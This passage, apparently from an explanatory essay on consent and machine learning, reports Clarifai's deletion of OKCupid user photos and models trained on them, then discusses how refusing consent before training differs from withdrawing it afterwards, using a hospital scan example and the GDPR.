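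The recipient, the face recognition company Clarifai, deleted the material anyway. According to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), Clarifai certified in April that it had deleted three million photographs, and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on them. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. The company had received the photographs almost 12 years earlier, in 2014, and did not say how many models it had trained or how long it had used them.

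### Refusing before training and withdrawing afterwards

If a woman refuses to let a hospital train a model on her scan, the hospital can leave the file out, and the scan will have no effect on the model or anything made with it. If she agrees but changes her mind a year later, the hospital may already have shared the model with other hospitals, fine-tuned it for three uses and used it to produce synthetic scans. Deleting her original file would not change any of those models or synthetic scans.

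The law also treats the two decisions differently. Withdrawing consent under the GDPR isn't retroactive, so the woman can't demand that the hospital act as if she had never agreed. She can ask it to stop using her data and to erase what it still holds. If her scan left no personal data in the model, the hospital can normally keep using the model. She may object to the model's purpose, but withdrawing consent gives her no general right to stop the hospital from using it.

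If some personal data did remain, she would have trouble checking whether the hospital had removed them. A membership test would probably miss a single scan even before the removal, so a negative result afterwards would be weak evidence that the scan had been removed. She would have to trust the hospital's records or ask a regulator to inspect them.

If a patient refuses consent before training begins, the hospital can simply leave out their scan, but if they withdraw later, it may have to rebuild the model. A consent form should therefore give the date on which training will begin, so that patients know how long they have to change their minds. Withdrawing after that date can still keep the scan out of future models and stop the hospital from passing it on. Even an early refusal doesn't protect a patient completely, because a developer can still obtain a copy of the scan from someone else,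 and a model can infer an illness from what it learned about other patients.
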